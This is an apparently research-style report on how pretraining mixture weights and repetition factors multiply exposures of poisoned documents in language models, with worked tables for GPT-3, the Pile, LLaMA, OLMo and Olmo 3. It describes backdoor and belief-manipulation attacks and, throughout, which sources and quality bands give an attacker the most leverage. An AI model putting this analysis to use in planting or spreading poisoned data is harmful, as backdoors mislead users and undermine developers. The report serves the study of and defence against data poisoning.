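# How repeated data sources multiply the effect of poisoned documents in language model pretraining

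## How a training mixture decides how often a document is seen

Pretraining is the first stage in training a large language model. The model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of documents, most of them from the public internet. Developers then train it further, in a stage called post-training, to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) point out in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* that developers often check post-training data by hand, but a pretraining set is far too large for that. Anyone who publishes text online may therefore contribute to a model, and some of those people may want to change how it behaves.

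Developers count text in tokens, the words and word fragments that a program called a tokenizer splits it into. *Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024) describes an open English corpus of about 3,059 billion tokens. About 2,479 billion come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, 411 billion from code on GitHub, and only 4.3 billion from Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks. Each of these is a *source*, a named part of the training data. A *curated source* is one that developers choose as a whole for its quality, such as an encyclopedia, books, scientific papers or filtered code. A source's *pool* is the text available from it before any sampling.

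A developer can repeat some sources during training and use only part of others. Because good text is scarcer than web text, the same training run may cover an encyclopedia several times and never reach the end of the crawl. A source's *mixture weight* is its share of all training tokens, and the weights together make up the training mixture. Drawing on a source more than once is called *upsampling*, and using only part of it is called *downsampling*. In the software that Soldaini and colleagues released with their corpus, a developer can upsample by reading the same files again while assembling the mix. This repeats every document in those files regardless of quality, so a page that an attacker has altered enters the run as often as the pages around it.

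### Poisoned documents

A *poisoned document* is one that an attacker has placed or altered to change how a model trained on it behaves. Often the aim is a *backdoor*, a behaviour that the model learns but shows only when a trigger, usually a short phrase, is present. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested a harmless backdoor that makes the model switch from English to German. Another kind of backdoor, the denial-of-service attack, makes the model write gibberish after the trigger. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and was a partner in the study, notes that someone could put the trigger on certain websites so that models fail whenever they retrieve those pages. Standard tests can miss such a backdoor because they are unlikely to contain the trigger.

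Belief manipulation works without a trigger, so it can affect anyone who asks about the subject of the altered belief. Zhang and colleagues trained models on dialogues that favour one product over another or assert a false fact, and one of their models later answered that Texas is slightly smaller than California.

This report uses two measures of dose. An *exposure* is one use of a poisoned document in training. The *poisoning rate* is the share of all training tokens that are poisoned. The two can look very different for the same attack. Souly and colleagues installed a gibberish backdoor in a model with 13 billion parameters using 250 poisoned documents, which made up 0.00016% of its training tokens.

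### The repetition factor

Suppose a run has a budget of T tokens and the developer gives one source a weight w. The run draws w × T tokens from that source. If the source's pool holds P tokens, the number of passes through the pool is

R = (w × T) / P

R is the *repetition factor*, the average number of times the run uses each document in the pool. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (Sedova, Seto and colleagues, 2026) and *Repetition Mismatch* (Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues, 2026) both use this expression. Both papers study how far developers can repeat scarce text, and neither covers poisoning. P must be the size of the pool after filtering and deduplication (the removal of duplicate text), because the developer samples from that filtered pool.

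R depends on the token budget and the pool size as well as the weight. In a run of 1,000 billion tokens, a weight of 1% means 10 billion tokens, which is ten passes through a pool of 1 billion tokens or a tenth of a pass through a pool of 100 billion. Zhou and colleagues show that developers who choose their weights in a short trial run and keep them for the full run unintentionally change the repetition. A run sixteen times as long makes sixteen times as many passes through a small source. Without the budget and pool sizes, readers therefore cannot tell from a published list of weights how many times a poisoned document would be seen.

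Some developers instead choose the number of repetitions first and derive the weights from it. For *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), a corpus of public-domain and openly licensed text, they aimed for a maximum of six repetitions over a run of 1 trillion tokens. They assumed that the smaller sources were of high quality and weighted them to repeat six times. A pool of 4 billion tokens would need a weight of 2.4%.

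A factor below one is an average over the pool, and it does not normally mean that a run trains on only part of each document. If the factor is 0.5 and the developer samples whole documents without repeats, about half the documents enter the run once and the other half stay out. A single poisoned document then has an even chance of staying out, while a hundred of them yield around 50 exposures, usually between 40 and 60. If the developer instead draws each document from the full pool, so that repeats are possible, about 61% of documents stay out, 30% appear once and 9% appear more than once. The average is still 0.5. Fractional factors above one work in a similar way. At 2.5, with evenly spread passes, half the documents enter twice and half three times.

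All this assumes that the developer samples every document in a pool at the same rate. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, instead used *quality-aware upsampling* for web text, in which a quality classifier's score determines how often a document repeats. Under such a scheme, a source with a factor of 0.5 can still contain pages that the training run uses several times.

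### From placed documents to exposures

Putting a document on the web does not put it in a pool. Developers train on a *snapshot*, a dated copy of a source, so the text has to be there when someone makes the copy. It then has to come through text extraction, filtering and deduplication. Write n for the number of poisoned documents that an attacker places in a source, and s for the chance that each one survives these steps. The expected number of exposures is

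E = n × s × R

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, divide the path to the training set in much the same way. They multiply the chance that a web page accepts outside text, the chance that the text appears in the crawler's extracted output, and the chance that the page passes the filters. They simulated comments instead of posting them on live sites, and estimated the last two chances at 71.9% and 5.5%. About four of every 100 comments already on a page would therefore reach the pool, and at a repetition factor of 0.5 the expected number of exposures from those four is two.

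The 4% survival rate applies only to one kind of text and one set of filters, modelled on those for Olmo 3, but it shows how much survival can affect how often a document is seen. The formula multiplies the chance of survival, s, by the repetition, R, so a source with three times the repetition gives an attacker no advantage if a document is a third as likely to survive there.

E is also an average, and a looser one than R, because if an attacker writes many documents to one pattern, a single filter may remove all of them or none. E is then a poor forecast of any particular run, where the number of exposures may be close to zero or close to n × R. The formula also omits exposures from copies of the same text in a second source. It omits *synthetic rewrites* too, which are new training texts that a model produces from an existing document, such as a paraphrase or a set of questions and answers,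 and which in a sense add exposures as well.

### A worked example

A hypothetical training run has a budget of 1,000 billion tokens and three sources: a web crawl of 1,600 billion tokens, a collection of filtered code of 94 billion, and an encyclopedia of 4 billion. The crawl gets a weight of 80%, the code 18.8% and the encyclopedia 1.2%. The table shows exposures for 100 poisoned documents that have already survived curation, so s is no longer needed.

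| Source | Pool (billion tokens) | Mixture weight | Tokens drawn (billion) | Repetition factor | Exposures from 100 surviving documents | Poisoning rate with 1% of the pool poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web crawl | 1,600 | 80% | 800 | 0.5 | 50 | 0.8% |
| Code | 94 | 18.8% | 188 | 2 | 200 | 0.188% |
| Encyclopedia | 4 | 1.2% | 12 | 3 | 300 | 0.012% |

The same 100 documents give six times as many exposures in the encyclopedia as in the crawl. An attacker would need 600 surviving documents in the crawl to get 300 exposures.

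### Weight and factor

The last column of the table ranks the sources in the opposite order, and it is easy to slide from one ranking to the other. An attacker with a fixed number of documents gains from a high repetition factor. Now suppose the attacker controls a fixed fraction f of a source instead. The run draws w × T tokens from that source, and a fraction f of them carries poison. Dividing by the budget T leaves

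poisoning rate = f × w

When an attacker controls a given fraction of a source, the poisoning rate depends on the source's mixture weight, not its size. Control of 1% of the crawl gives a poisoning rate of 0.8%, against 0.012% for 1% of the encyclopedia, even though the run goes over the encyclopedia three times and covers only half of the crawl. But comparing equal fractions gives the crawl attacker 400 times as much text, since 1% of the crawl is 16 billion tokens and 1% of the encyclopedia is 40 million.

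Large sources tend to have a high weight and a low factor. In the Olmo 3 mix, the web crawl supplied 76.1% of the tokens at a factor of about 0.55, while GitHub code supplied 6.89% at a factor of about 3.

Zhang and colleagues mostly assume an attacker who controls 0.1% of the training data, or a billion tokens for every trillion. Souly and colleagues object that such volumes become unrealistic as training sets grow, so they fix the number of poisoned documents instead. A fixed number fits an outsider who publishes or edits one page at a time, and the repetition factor multiplies how often the model sees those pages. A fixed fraction better suits someone with a standing position in a source, such as the owner of a very large website. If the developer doubles the training budget without changing the weights or pools, the model sees a given set of poisoned documents twice as often, but the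 poisoning rate stays the same because the amount of clean text also doubles.

In a fixed-fraction case, Zhang and colleagues also estimate that an attacker could poison up to 0.27% of the training data of OLMo, a predecessor of Olmo 3, through Wikipedia. They multiply the 6.5% of English Wikipedia that Nicholas Carlini and colleagues estimate an attacker could alter by a weight of 4.3% for Wikipedia in OLMo's training data. The method is sound, but the weight looks too high. OLMo was trained on the Dolma corpus, in which Soldaini and colleagues count 4.3 *billion* tokens from Wikipedia and Wikibooks out of 3,059 billion, or about 0.14%. Wikipedia would need some thirty passes to reach a weight of 4.3%. With a weight of 0.14%, the poisoning rate is roughly 0.009%, which is well below the 0.1% in most of Zhang and colleagues' experiments but above the 0.001% at which their gibberish attack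 persisted through post-training.

The invented mixture offers a sixfold gain to an attacker with a fixed number of documents. Whether real mixtures offer a similar gain depends on how large their factors are, whether encyclopedias and code are in fact the sources with the high ones, and how much effect a repeat has. The *effective dose* is the number of distinct poisoned documents, each used once, that would have the same effect as the exposures that occurred. The 300 exposures from the encyclopedia are an effective dose of 300 if each repeat has as much effect as the first pass, and 100 if repeats have none. The choice of target also depends on how hard each source is to reach. Anthropic argues that the main obstacle for attackers was getting text into a training set at all, and that the exact number of documents they could insert mattered much less. If the effort of getting one document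 into the encyclopedia would get seven into the crawl, the crawl is the better target in this mixture, even if every repeat has the full effect of a first pass.

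## How often published mixtures repeat each source

In the invented mixture, the model saw each encyclopedia document six times as often as each web crawl document. Real mixtures have had gaps that wide or slightly wider, but the encyclopedia is not always the source repeated more. In 2020 OpenAI trained GPT-3 on each Wikipedia page nearly eight times as often as on a page from its web crawl. In Olmo 3, five years later, the average Wikipedia page appeared less than once, and only mathematical web pages and code appeared much more often than pages from the crawl.

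### From GPT-3 to OLMo 2

The GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), lists the size, sampling weight and repetition factor of five sources. The training run of 300 billion tokens covered 44% of a filtered crawl of 410 billion tokens and went through the 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia 3.4 times. It went through WebText2, a set of web pages that OpenAI collected by scraping links, 2.9 times. It repeated the Books1 collection 1.9 times but covered only 43% of Books2. OpenAI sampled more often from the sources it considered better, and accepted "a small amount of overfitting" as a result.

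The published figures are slightly inconsistent. WebText2's 22% weight in a run of 300 billion tokens is 66 billion tokens, which is 3.5 passes through its pool of 19 billion, but the published figure is 2.9. Rounding doesn't explain the difference. The factors in this table are probably accurate to within about 20%, which is enough to rank the sources.

Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021) followed OpenAI's example in *The Pile*, an open corpus of 22 sources. They gave Wikipedia three passes, a set of classic books from Project Gutenberg two and a half, most scientific papers two, and both the crawl and GitHub one. These numbers apply to one pass through the weighted corpus, or about 395 billion tokens at the paper's average of 0.293 tokens per byte. Training for half as long halves the number of passes for every source, but a Wikipedia page still appears three times as often as a crawl page.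 The ratio of a source's passes to the crawl's is therefore a better basis for comparing mixtures than the number of passes.

Meta's first *LLaMA* models (2023) show the same effect of run length. In the runs of 1.4 trillion tokens, Wikipedia had a factor of 2.45 and books 2.23, and Meta used most of the other data only once. Meta kept the same weights for its runs of 1 trillion tokens, which lowered Wikipedia's factor to 1.75. Wikipedia's weight in LLaMA was 4.5%, close to the 4.3% that Zhang and colleagues assumed for OLMo. Meta reached that weight in fewer than three passes because it included Wikipedia in 20 languages, about 26 billion tokens, compared with about 4 billion in Dolma.

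The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) adjusted its sources more lightly in Dolma 1.7, a later version of Dolma. According to Ai2's *OLMo 1.7–7B*, sampling reduces the collection from 2.3 trillion tokens to a mixture of 1.7 trillion. The exact counts are in a Hugging Face discussion thread, *What is the total # tokens after sampling proportion*, where a maintainer corrected an error in the public description of the data. Ai2 used Wikipedia and Wikibooks twice, about half of its own crawl pages, and everything else once. Including C4 and RefinedWeb, two web collections from other developers, web text was used an average of 0.67 times.

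The model's Hugging Face page lists a first training stage of 2 trillion tokens, or 1.17 passes through the mixture, which raises Wikipedia's factor to 2.3 and web text's to 0.78. Ai2 then trained the model for another 50 billion tokens on a higher-quality subset that included all the available Wikipedia text and none of Ai2's own crawl pages. If this second stage went through Wikipedia once, a poisoned Wikipedia page had about 3.3 exposures in total, nearly a third of them in the second stage.

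With OLMo 2, Ai2 moved the repetition of Wikipedia entirely into this short final stage, which developers call mid-training. The 7-billion-parameter model made a single pass through a pretraining mixture of 3.9 trillion tokens, so every source had a factor of 1. Its mid-training then covered Wikipedia once more, but only about 3% of a filtered set of web pages. Over both stages, the model was trained on each Wikipedia page about twice as often as on a typical web page, an advantage for an attacker that the pretraining table alone doesn't show. One of the mid-training mixtures for the larger models repeated Wikipedia four times.

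The table gives factors for the main pretraining stage alone. A dash means that the mixture does not list that kind of source separately.

| Mixture and token budget | Web crawl | Encyclopedia | Books | Code | Papers | Mathematics | Encyclopedia relative to crawl |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 2020 (300 billion) | 0.44 | 3.4 | 1.9 and 0.43 | – | – | – | 7.7 |
| The Pile, 2021 (one pass, about 395 billion) | 1.0 | 3.0 | 1.5 to 2.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
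| LLaMA, 2023 (1.4 trillion) | about 1 | 2.45 | 2.23 | 1 or less | about 1 | – | about 2.5 |
| Dolma 1.7 in OLMo 1.7, 2024 (2 trillion) | 0.78 | 2.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 3.0 |
| OLMo 2 7B, 2024 (3.9 trillion) | 1.0 | 1.0 | – | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Dolma 3 Mix in Olmo 3 7B, 2025 (5.93 trillion) | 0.55 | 0.68 | – | 3.0 | 0.83 and 2.4 | 4.5 | 1.2 |

### Dolma 3 Mix

Ai2 trained Olmo 3 on a mixture called Dolma 3 Mix. *Olmo 3* gives the size of each pool and the number of tokens Ai2 drew from it. Dividing the tokens drawn by the pool size gives each pool's repetition factor.

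| Source | Pool (billion tokens) | Tokens in the mix (billion) | Mixture weight | Repetition factor | Relative to crawl |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web crawl | 8,140 | 4,510 | 76.1% | 0.55 | 1.0 |
| Academic PDFs | 972 | 805 | 13.6% | 0.83 | 1.5 |
| GitHub code | 137 | 409 | 6.89% | 3.0 | 5.4 |
| arXiv papers | 21.4 | 50.8 | 0.86% | 2.4 | 4.3 |
| FineMath | 34.1 | 152 | 2.56% | 4.5 | 8.0 |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.69 | 2.51 | 0.04% | 0.68 | 1.2 |

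These figures apply to the 7-billion-parameter model. Ai2 pretrained the 32-billion-parameter model on 5.5 trillion tokens, which lowers each factor by about 7%, to 2.8 for code and 4.1 for FineMath. The ratios to the crawl stay the same.

FineMath, the source with the highest factor, consists of Common Crawl pages with educational mathematical content. Ai2 kept those that a classifier scored at least 3 out of 4. A page can therefore gain an eightfold advantage over the average crawl page because of its subject and classifier score, without any editor reviewing it. In GPT-3 and LLaMA, by contrast, the most repeated source was Wikipedia, which volunteers monitor, though how much that protects it is a separate question.

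A Wikipedia page had a good chance of being left out of the run altogether, which the average does not show. The pool has 6.67 million documents and the mix 4.24 million, so at least 36% of the pages were left out. For other sources, the document counts roughly confirm the factors calculated from tokens. The mix has 4.5 times as many FineMath documents as the pool and 3.1 times as many code files. A note in the paper describes the counts for the mix as unique documents. That cannot be right for code, because the mix would then contain 526 million different files from a pool of 167 million. The counts must include repeats, at least for the upsampled sources.

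The factor of 3 for code is also an average over programming languages. Ai2 optimised the shares of the languages separately, and the resulting mixture favours Python over Java and Markdown. A poisoned Python file would probably have appeared more than three times and a Markdown file fewer than three times, but the table does not break the factor down by language. The factor varies even more in web text, because Ai2 also repeated pages according to their quality scores.

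Mid-training adds to these exposures, as it did for earlier Ai2 models. The Olmo 3 mid-training mixture includes 10 billion tokens of code from the same GitHub collection. It also includes questions and answers that a model generated from Wikipedia, which are not counted in the factor of 0.68.

Ai2's models went from doubling Wikipedia in 2024 to sampling it at nearly the same rate as the crawl in 2025, while code went from about one pass to three. It is less certain whether the field as a whole has moved in this direction. *Olmo 3* describes its sources as largely the same types that other open recipes use, but two developers can use the same sources and repeat them very differently. The Common Pile, also released in 2025, set a target of six passes for small sources, whatever their subject. Two recipes are weak evidence of a trend. At most, they show that a source's reputation no longer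 predicts how often it is repeated.

### What became of books

Books once made up a large part of published mixtures, with a combined weight of 16% in GPT-3 and 15% in the Pile. Their weight was 4.5% in LLaMA, and the three book collections in the *Stable LM 2 1.6B Technical Report* (2024) add up to 1.5%. Dolma 1.7 contained 5.3 billion tokens of Project Gutenberg books, or 0.3% of its mixture, and Dolma 3 Mix has no separate book source.

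The decline in weight did not always mean less repetition. Stability AI trained Stable LM 2 on six passes through BookCorpusOpen and four passes each through the Gutenberg books and a set of fan fiction. Six passes is tied with the Common Pile's target for the highest repetition of a named source in the mixtures discussed so far. BookCorpusOpen has only about 1.5 billion tokens, so six passes gave it a weight of just 0.45%.

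Copyright explains part of the decline. The largest book collection in the Pile was Books3, a copy of the contents of the private file-sharing site Bibliotik that the programmer Shawn Presser had made available. Gao and colleagues included it because long books help a model learn to handle long passages and tell coherent stories. LLaMA's book data consisted of Books3 and Project Gutenberg, and according to *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026), Meta trained the first three generations of its Llama models on Books3. The collection was later withdrawn because of copyright complaints. Held, Paranjape and colleagues (2025) chose Dolma over the Pile for the experiments in *Optimizing Pretraining Data Mixtures with LLM-Estimated Utility* because the Pile had lost sections to copyright problems and no longer allowed a direct comparison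 with earlier work.

Withdrawing a book dataset stops new downloads, but developers who already have a copy can keep training on it, so the absence of books from open recipes is weak evidence about whether closed developers use them. The books that remain in open mixtures are poor targets for an attacker. The Gutenberg set in the Pile contains only works from before 1919, and its documents average about 399 KiB, compared with 1.1 KiB for a Wikipedia article, so one altered page is a small part of each exposure.

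### Weights by hand and by rule

OpenAI chose the weights for GPT-3 by judgement, and Gao and colleagues chose theirs in much the same way. In Dolma 1.7, Ai2 doubled Wikipedia and halved the crawl, but it never published how it chose those proportions. Held and colleagues suppose that Ai2 combined its researchers' intuition with the results of trial runs.

They tested nine existing ways of setting weights on Dolma 1.7, including Ai2's own choice, with models of up to 4.1 billion parameters. A short run normally repeats very little data, so in half of the experiments they first shrank every source in proportion. The small sources then ran out as quickly as they would in a run of 1.6 trillion tokens. A simple rule called UniMax performed best in both halves. It divides the training tokens as equally as possible among the sources, but stops adding to a source after a set number of repeats.

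UniMax's allocation does not depend on what a source contains, and small sources reach the limit first. With a limit of two passes and a budget of 1.6 trillion tokens, the rule would include every source in Dolma 1.7 with fewer than about 90 billion tokens exactly twice. These sources include Wikipedia, the Gutenberg books, scientific papers and forum posts. The four largest portions of web text would each get roughly half a pass. An attacker who knew a developer used this rule could work out the most repeated sources from their sizes alone.

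### Weights by regression

Ai2 set the weights for Dolma 3 Mix by a different method, which *Olmix* (Chen, Murray and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail. The developer trains many small *proxy models*, each on a different random mixture, and uses their results to predict how a large model would perform on untried mixtures. For Olmo 3, Ai2 trained about five proxies for every source or topic in the mixture. Each proxy had 30 million parameters and was trained on 3 billion tokens.

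Ai2 then scored each proxy on a set of test tasks in bits per byte, which measures how well a model predicts the correct answer. Lower is better. For each task i, the method fits a curve to these scores:

predicted score = c_i + exp(A_i · p)

Here p is the list of mixture weights, c_i is a constant, and A_i holds one number for each source. A negative number in A_i means that a greater weight for that source improves the score on the task. The last step is to find the weights with the lowest average predicted score, subject to the condition that for every source

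w ≤ k × P / T

Since the repetition factor is w × T / P, the condition simply means that no factor may exceed k.

Methods for choosing mixture weights have only recently begun to limit repetition. Chen and colleagues compared six earlier methods and found that none had such a limit. One is RegMix, which trained 512 proxy models for 17 sources and fitted decision trees to the results. Without a limit, a method can recommend more text from a source than exists. If code makes up 5% of the available data and the method proposes a weight of 40%, a run as long as the whole collection would go through the code eight times.

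The choice of test tasks explains much of the rise in code and mathematics. The tasks for Olmo 3 covered mathematics, programming and question answering, so the regression gave more weight to text that helped with those. When Ai2 weighted the three differently, the method produced different mixtures. The repetition factor of a source therefore depends on what the developer wants the model to be good at.

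The reason for Wikipedia's low factor is less obvious. Wikipedia makes up 0.040% of the Dolma 3 pool and 0.042% of the mix, so Ai2 sampled it roughly in proportion to its size. The regression may have found no benefit in more Wikipedia, or the method may hardly have tested the question. At its natural share, Wikipedia would supply only about 1.2 million of the 3 billion tokens in a proxy run, which is very little data for measuring an effect. The method that Chen and colleagues recommend also penalises weights that are far from the natural shares. In any case, Ai2 preferred on principle to save small, valuable sources for mid-training.

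It is still unclear how much better regression is than a simple rule. In a test with 64 sources and topics, Chen and colleagues report an improvement of about 12% over sampling in proportion to size. But in experiments by Held and colleagues, UniMax also beat proportional sampling, as well as the two learned methods they tried, though neither of those was a regression of this kind. The choice of method affects which sources make better targets for an attacker, because UniMax repeats small sources while regression repeats those that raise test scores.

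Setting the weights by regression also makes the repetition factors harder to predict. Developers add, remove and refilter sources until late in a project, and each change can shift the weights. Ai2 set the Dolma 3 weights in three rounds and added the academic PDFs only in the last. An attacker has to place text before the developer copies the source, when even the developer may not know the final factor.

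### The limit on repeats

Chen and colleagues tested how best to enforce a limit of four repeats. A developer can apply the limit to the mixtures used to train the proxy models, to the final choice of weights, or to both. The team used DCLM, an open collection of filtered web pages, divided into 24 topics, and trained models with 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens.

| Where the limit applies | Most repeats of any topic | Average bits per byte |
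|---|---|---|
| Proxy mixtures only | 5 | 0.775 |
| Final weights only | 4 | 0.765 |
| Both | 4 | 0.786 |

Limiting only the final weights gave the best score and stayed within the limit. When the limit applied only to the proxies, the proposed mixture still repeated one topic five times. Limiting both gave the worst score, probably because the proxies then covered too narrow a range of mixtures. The best and worst scores differ by about 2.7%. All three versions had a limit, so the experiment does not measure how much a limit reduces performance.

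They also raised the limit from two repeats to three, four and five, and tried having no limit. As the limit loosened, the weight of the most useful topics, such as software development, rose steadily, and the weight of literature fell. Literature seems to have had a larger share under tight limits because better text had run out. The method thus pushes the most useful topics up to whatever limit the developer sets, so that limit largely determines how often documents on those topics repeat.

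In Olmo 3, Ai2 avoided repeating any source or topic more than about four to seven times. FineMath was repeated 4.5 times, which is within that range, so the limit may well have kept Ai2 from repeating it more, although the published figures cannot confirm this. At the same weights, a run twice as long would have repeated FineMath nine times, so Ai2 would have had to lower its weight or find more mathematical text to stay within the limit.

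Such a limit caps how much an attacker can gain by choosing which source to poison. With seven repeats of the favoured source and a crawl factor of 0.55, the largest possible advantage over the average crawl page is about thirteenfold, while the largest in the actual mixture is eightfold. Developers adopted these limits because too much repetition harms a model's performance, and the cap on an attacker's advantage is a side effect.

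### What closed laboratories leave out

All of these repetition factors come from developers who published their pools and weights. The *Stable LM 2 1.6B Technical Report* notes that reports on other leading models often omit the data sources and sampling weights, which outsiders need to calculate how often each source is repeated.

*Data Mixture Inference* (2024) estimates a model's data mixture from its tokenizer, whose list of word fragments reflects how common they were in the text used to build it. These estimates can differ greatly from the pretraining mixture. For LLaMA, the method's estimate was 23.1% books and 11.3% web text, whereas Meta reported 4.5% books and 82% web text. The researchers suspect that Meta built the tokenizer from a different mixture, mostly of books. Developers also reuse each other's tokenizers. Llama 3 took the 100,000 entries of GPT-3.5's tokenizer and added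 27,744, so only the additions reflect Meta's own data. Even a perfect estimate would give the weights but not the pool sizes, so we still couldn't calculate the number of passes over each source.

Court cases and tests for memorised text can reveal that a developer used a particular source, as with Books3 and Llama, but not normally how many times the model was trained on it. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate how many exposures a given number of poisoned documents would produce in a closed model, or tell which source is repeated most. The open recipes suggest factors of about two to six for favoured sources. Closed developers may well use higher factors, since the largest training runs increasingly outgrow the supply of text, as Held and colleagues point out.

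## Repetition by quality score within the web crawl

The web crawl's repetition factor of 0.55 in Olmo 3 is an average that hardly any individual page matches. Ai2 left most crawl pages out of the run and allowed others to appear up to seven times, depending on their quality scores. The number of times a poisoned web page is repeated therefore depends on its score. A top-ranked page could appear more often than a page from any named source in the mix, including FineMath at 4.5, and about ten times as often as a Wikipedia page.

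### From scores to repeats

Ai2 first removed duplicates from the crawl, partly so that any later repetition would be deliberate. A topic classifier then sorted the remaining 9.7 billion pages into 24 topics, such as politics, health and software development. Within each topic, Ai2 ranked the pages by quality score and cut the ranking into 20 bands of 5% each, making 480 groups.

Each page is ranked only against others in its topic, so the same score can rank high in one topic and in the middle of another. The classifier that assigns topics is also imprecise. In a test on 20,000 pages, only 61% of those it placed under software development had that label in the reference data.

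The regression that set the mixture weights also gave each topic a target number of tokens. If a topic has X tokens in the pool and a target of Z, its average repetition factor must be Z / X. Ai2 spread this average over the bands with an *upsampling curve*, f(x), where x is a page's position in the ranking from 0 (worst) to 1 (best):

f(x) = 0 for x < a

f(x) = C × (x − a)^p × e^(λ(x − a)) for x ≥ a

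The constant a is the share of the topic to discard, and C, p and λ determine the height and steepness of the curve. For every topic, Ai2 set a to 0.40 and searched for values of the other three that met these conditions:

- The area under the curve equals Z / X, so that the topic supplies its target number of tokens.
- The curve never falls as quality rises.
- The average height across the top band is at most 7, a limit that Ai2 chose by experiment.

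Each band's repetition factor is the average height of the curve across that band. The maximum factor is 7, but a topic can meet the conditions without reaching it. If a topic's average is 0.55, its top band could have any factor from 0.92 to 7. The factor is 0.92 if every page above the cut is used equally often.

### A worked curve

*Olmo 3* illustrates the method with a curve that discards the lowest 40% of pages and repeats the top 5% seven times. If this topic has the same average as the whole crawl, 0.55, the top 5% alone contributes 0.05 × 7 = 0.35, which leaves only 0.20 for the pages between the lowest 40% and the top 5%. The curve must therefore be very steep. The table gives the factors that follow from the formula, and the ends of any range come from setting either λ or p to zero.

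| Position in the topic's ranking | Repetition factor | Relative to the crawl average | Exposures from 100 poisoned pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest 40% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 40% to 70% | below 0.01 | below 0.02 | fewer than 1 |
| 70% to 80% | 0.05 to 0.08 | 0.1 to 0.2 | 5 to 8 |
| 80% to 85% | 0.3 | 0.6 | about 30 |
| 85% to 90% | 0.9 | 1.7 | about 90 |
| 90% to 95% | 2.5 to 2.7 | 4.7 | about 260 |
| Top 5% | 7 | 12.7 | 700 |

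One hundred poisoned pages spread evenly across the quality ranking would produce 55 exposures during training. If all of them were in the top band, they would produce 700. In the middle band they would produce almost none, because a page there is only slightly more likely to be included in training than a page below the cutoff. The top 5% of pages supply 64% of the topic's training tokens.

Ai2's document counts confirm that it left out far more than the lowest 40%. The crawl pool has 9.67 billion pages and the mix has 3.15 billion, so at least two thirds of the pages were never used in the run.

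Pages in the middle of the quality ranking appear more often in topics that the regression favoured, such as science and software development. With an average of 2 and the same limit of 7, a page of median quality would appear about once, while pages in the top band would still appear seven times. A topic's weight therefore matters most for poisoned pages of middling quality.

The formula for expected exposures, E = n × s × R, still works for the crawl if R is an average over the bands in which the poisoned pages fall:

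R = g₁ × r₁ + g₂ × r₂ + … + g₂₀ × r₂₀

Here g is the share of the poisoned pages in each band and r is that band's factor. It is easy to count the quality cut twice, because Graf and colleagues already include a quality threshold in their estimate of how many injected comments survive filtering. If that threshold is the 40% cut, the correct average factor for the survivors is 0.55 / 0.6, or 0.92, provided they are spread over the remaining bands like ordinary pages.

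### How much the method improved the models

Ai2 compared quality-aware upsampling with plain filtering, which keeps all pages above a quality threshold and uses each equally often. It trained 1-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens, repeating data as often as each filter would require in a run that draws 4.51 trillion tokens from the crawl.

The scores are again in bits per byte, where lower is better. Each is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer, divided by the answer's length in bytes. Lowering the score by 0.1 makes a 20-byte correct answer four times as probable.

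| Pages used | Repeats of each page | Question answering | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 50% | 1.1 | 1.042 | 0.863 | 0.943 |
| Top 30% | 1.8 | 1.031 | 0.870 | 0.880 |
| Top 10% | 5.6 | 1.041 | 0.858 | 0.939 |
| Top 5% | 11.1 | 1.065 | 0.843 | 0.930 |
| Quality-aware upsampling | varies by band | 1.000 | 0.740 | 0.719 |

Quality-aware upsampling scored 3% higher on question answering, 12% higher on mathematics and 18% higher on code than the best filter for each kind of task.

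These gains may overstate the value of repeating good pages. In a second experiment, also with 1-billion-parameter models, Ai2 compared ways of combining quality-aware upsampling with topic weights. Upsampling alone scored only 1.022, 0.821 and 0.809 there, which would be about 1%, 3% and 8% better than the best filters. The two experiments evidently had different set-ups. If the first also used the optimised topic weights, those weights produced part of its gain.

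The second experiment measures more cleanly what the curve adds to topic weights. Topic weights alone scored 1.005, 0.778 and 0.872, and adding the curve improved these to 0.993, 0.758 and 0.783. The gain was 10% for code but less than 3% for the other two. Averaging the token counts that the two methods proposed for each group of pages worked less well than the curve.

Even the smaller gains give developers a reason to repeat high-scoring pages. Returning to plain filtering would not necessarily reduce the model's exposure to poison, because a strict filter leaves so little text that a long training run has to repeat it. With the top 10% filter, a poisoned page that passed would appear 5.6 times. With the top 5% filter, it would appear 11 times, which is more than Ai2's limit allows.

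### What the classifier measures

The score comes from fastText, a simple program that sorts text by its words and short phrases and is used mainly for its speed. *MiniCPM4* (2025), a report on a family of small language models, estimates that a classifier based on a language model would need about 6,000 GPU hours to process 15 trillion tokens, while fastText needs less than 1,000 hours on a server with 80 CPUs.

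A developer trains such a classifier on one set of texts chosen as good examples and another chosen as bad ones. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) defines the score as a number between 0 and 1 that measures how likely the classifier is to identify a document as a member of the high-quality set. A high score therefore means that the document resembles the texts the developer chose as good examples.

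For Olmo 3, Ai2 used four sets of good examples. OpenHermes-2.5 is a collection of instructions with answers, and ELI5 comes from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. UltraChat and WildChat contain conversations with AI assistants. The bad examples were 30 gigabytes of ordinary web pages. Ai2 took the first two sets from the recipe for DCLM. Other developers have reused DCLM's classifier itself. IBM's *GneissWeb* (2025) dataset, for example, combines it with a second fastText classifier.

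This training does not teach the classifier to check facts or recognise an attack. A clear explanation of something false may contain much the same words as a clear explanation of something true. The score can also be a poor guide to ordinary usefulness. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025), which proposes a rival method, reports that a classifier trained on DCLM's choice of examples ranked a plain news sentence at the very bottom, with a 0% chance of being high quality. The sentence was about a fashion label buying supplies for medical workers.

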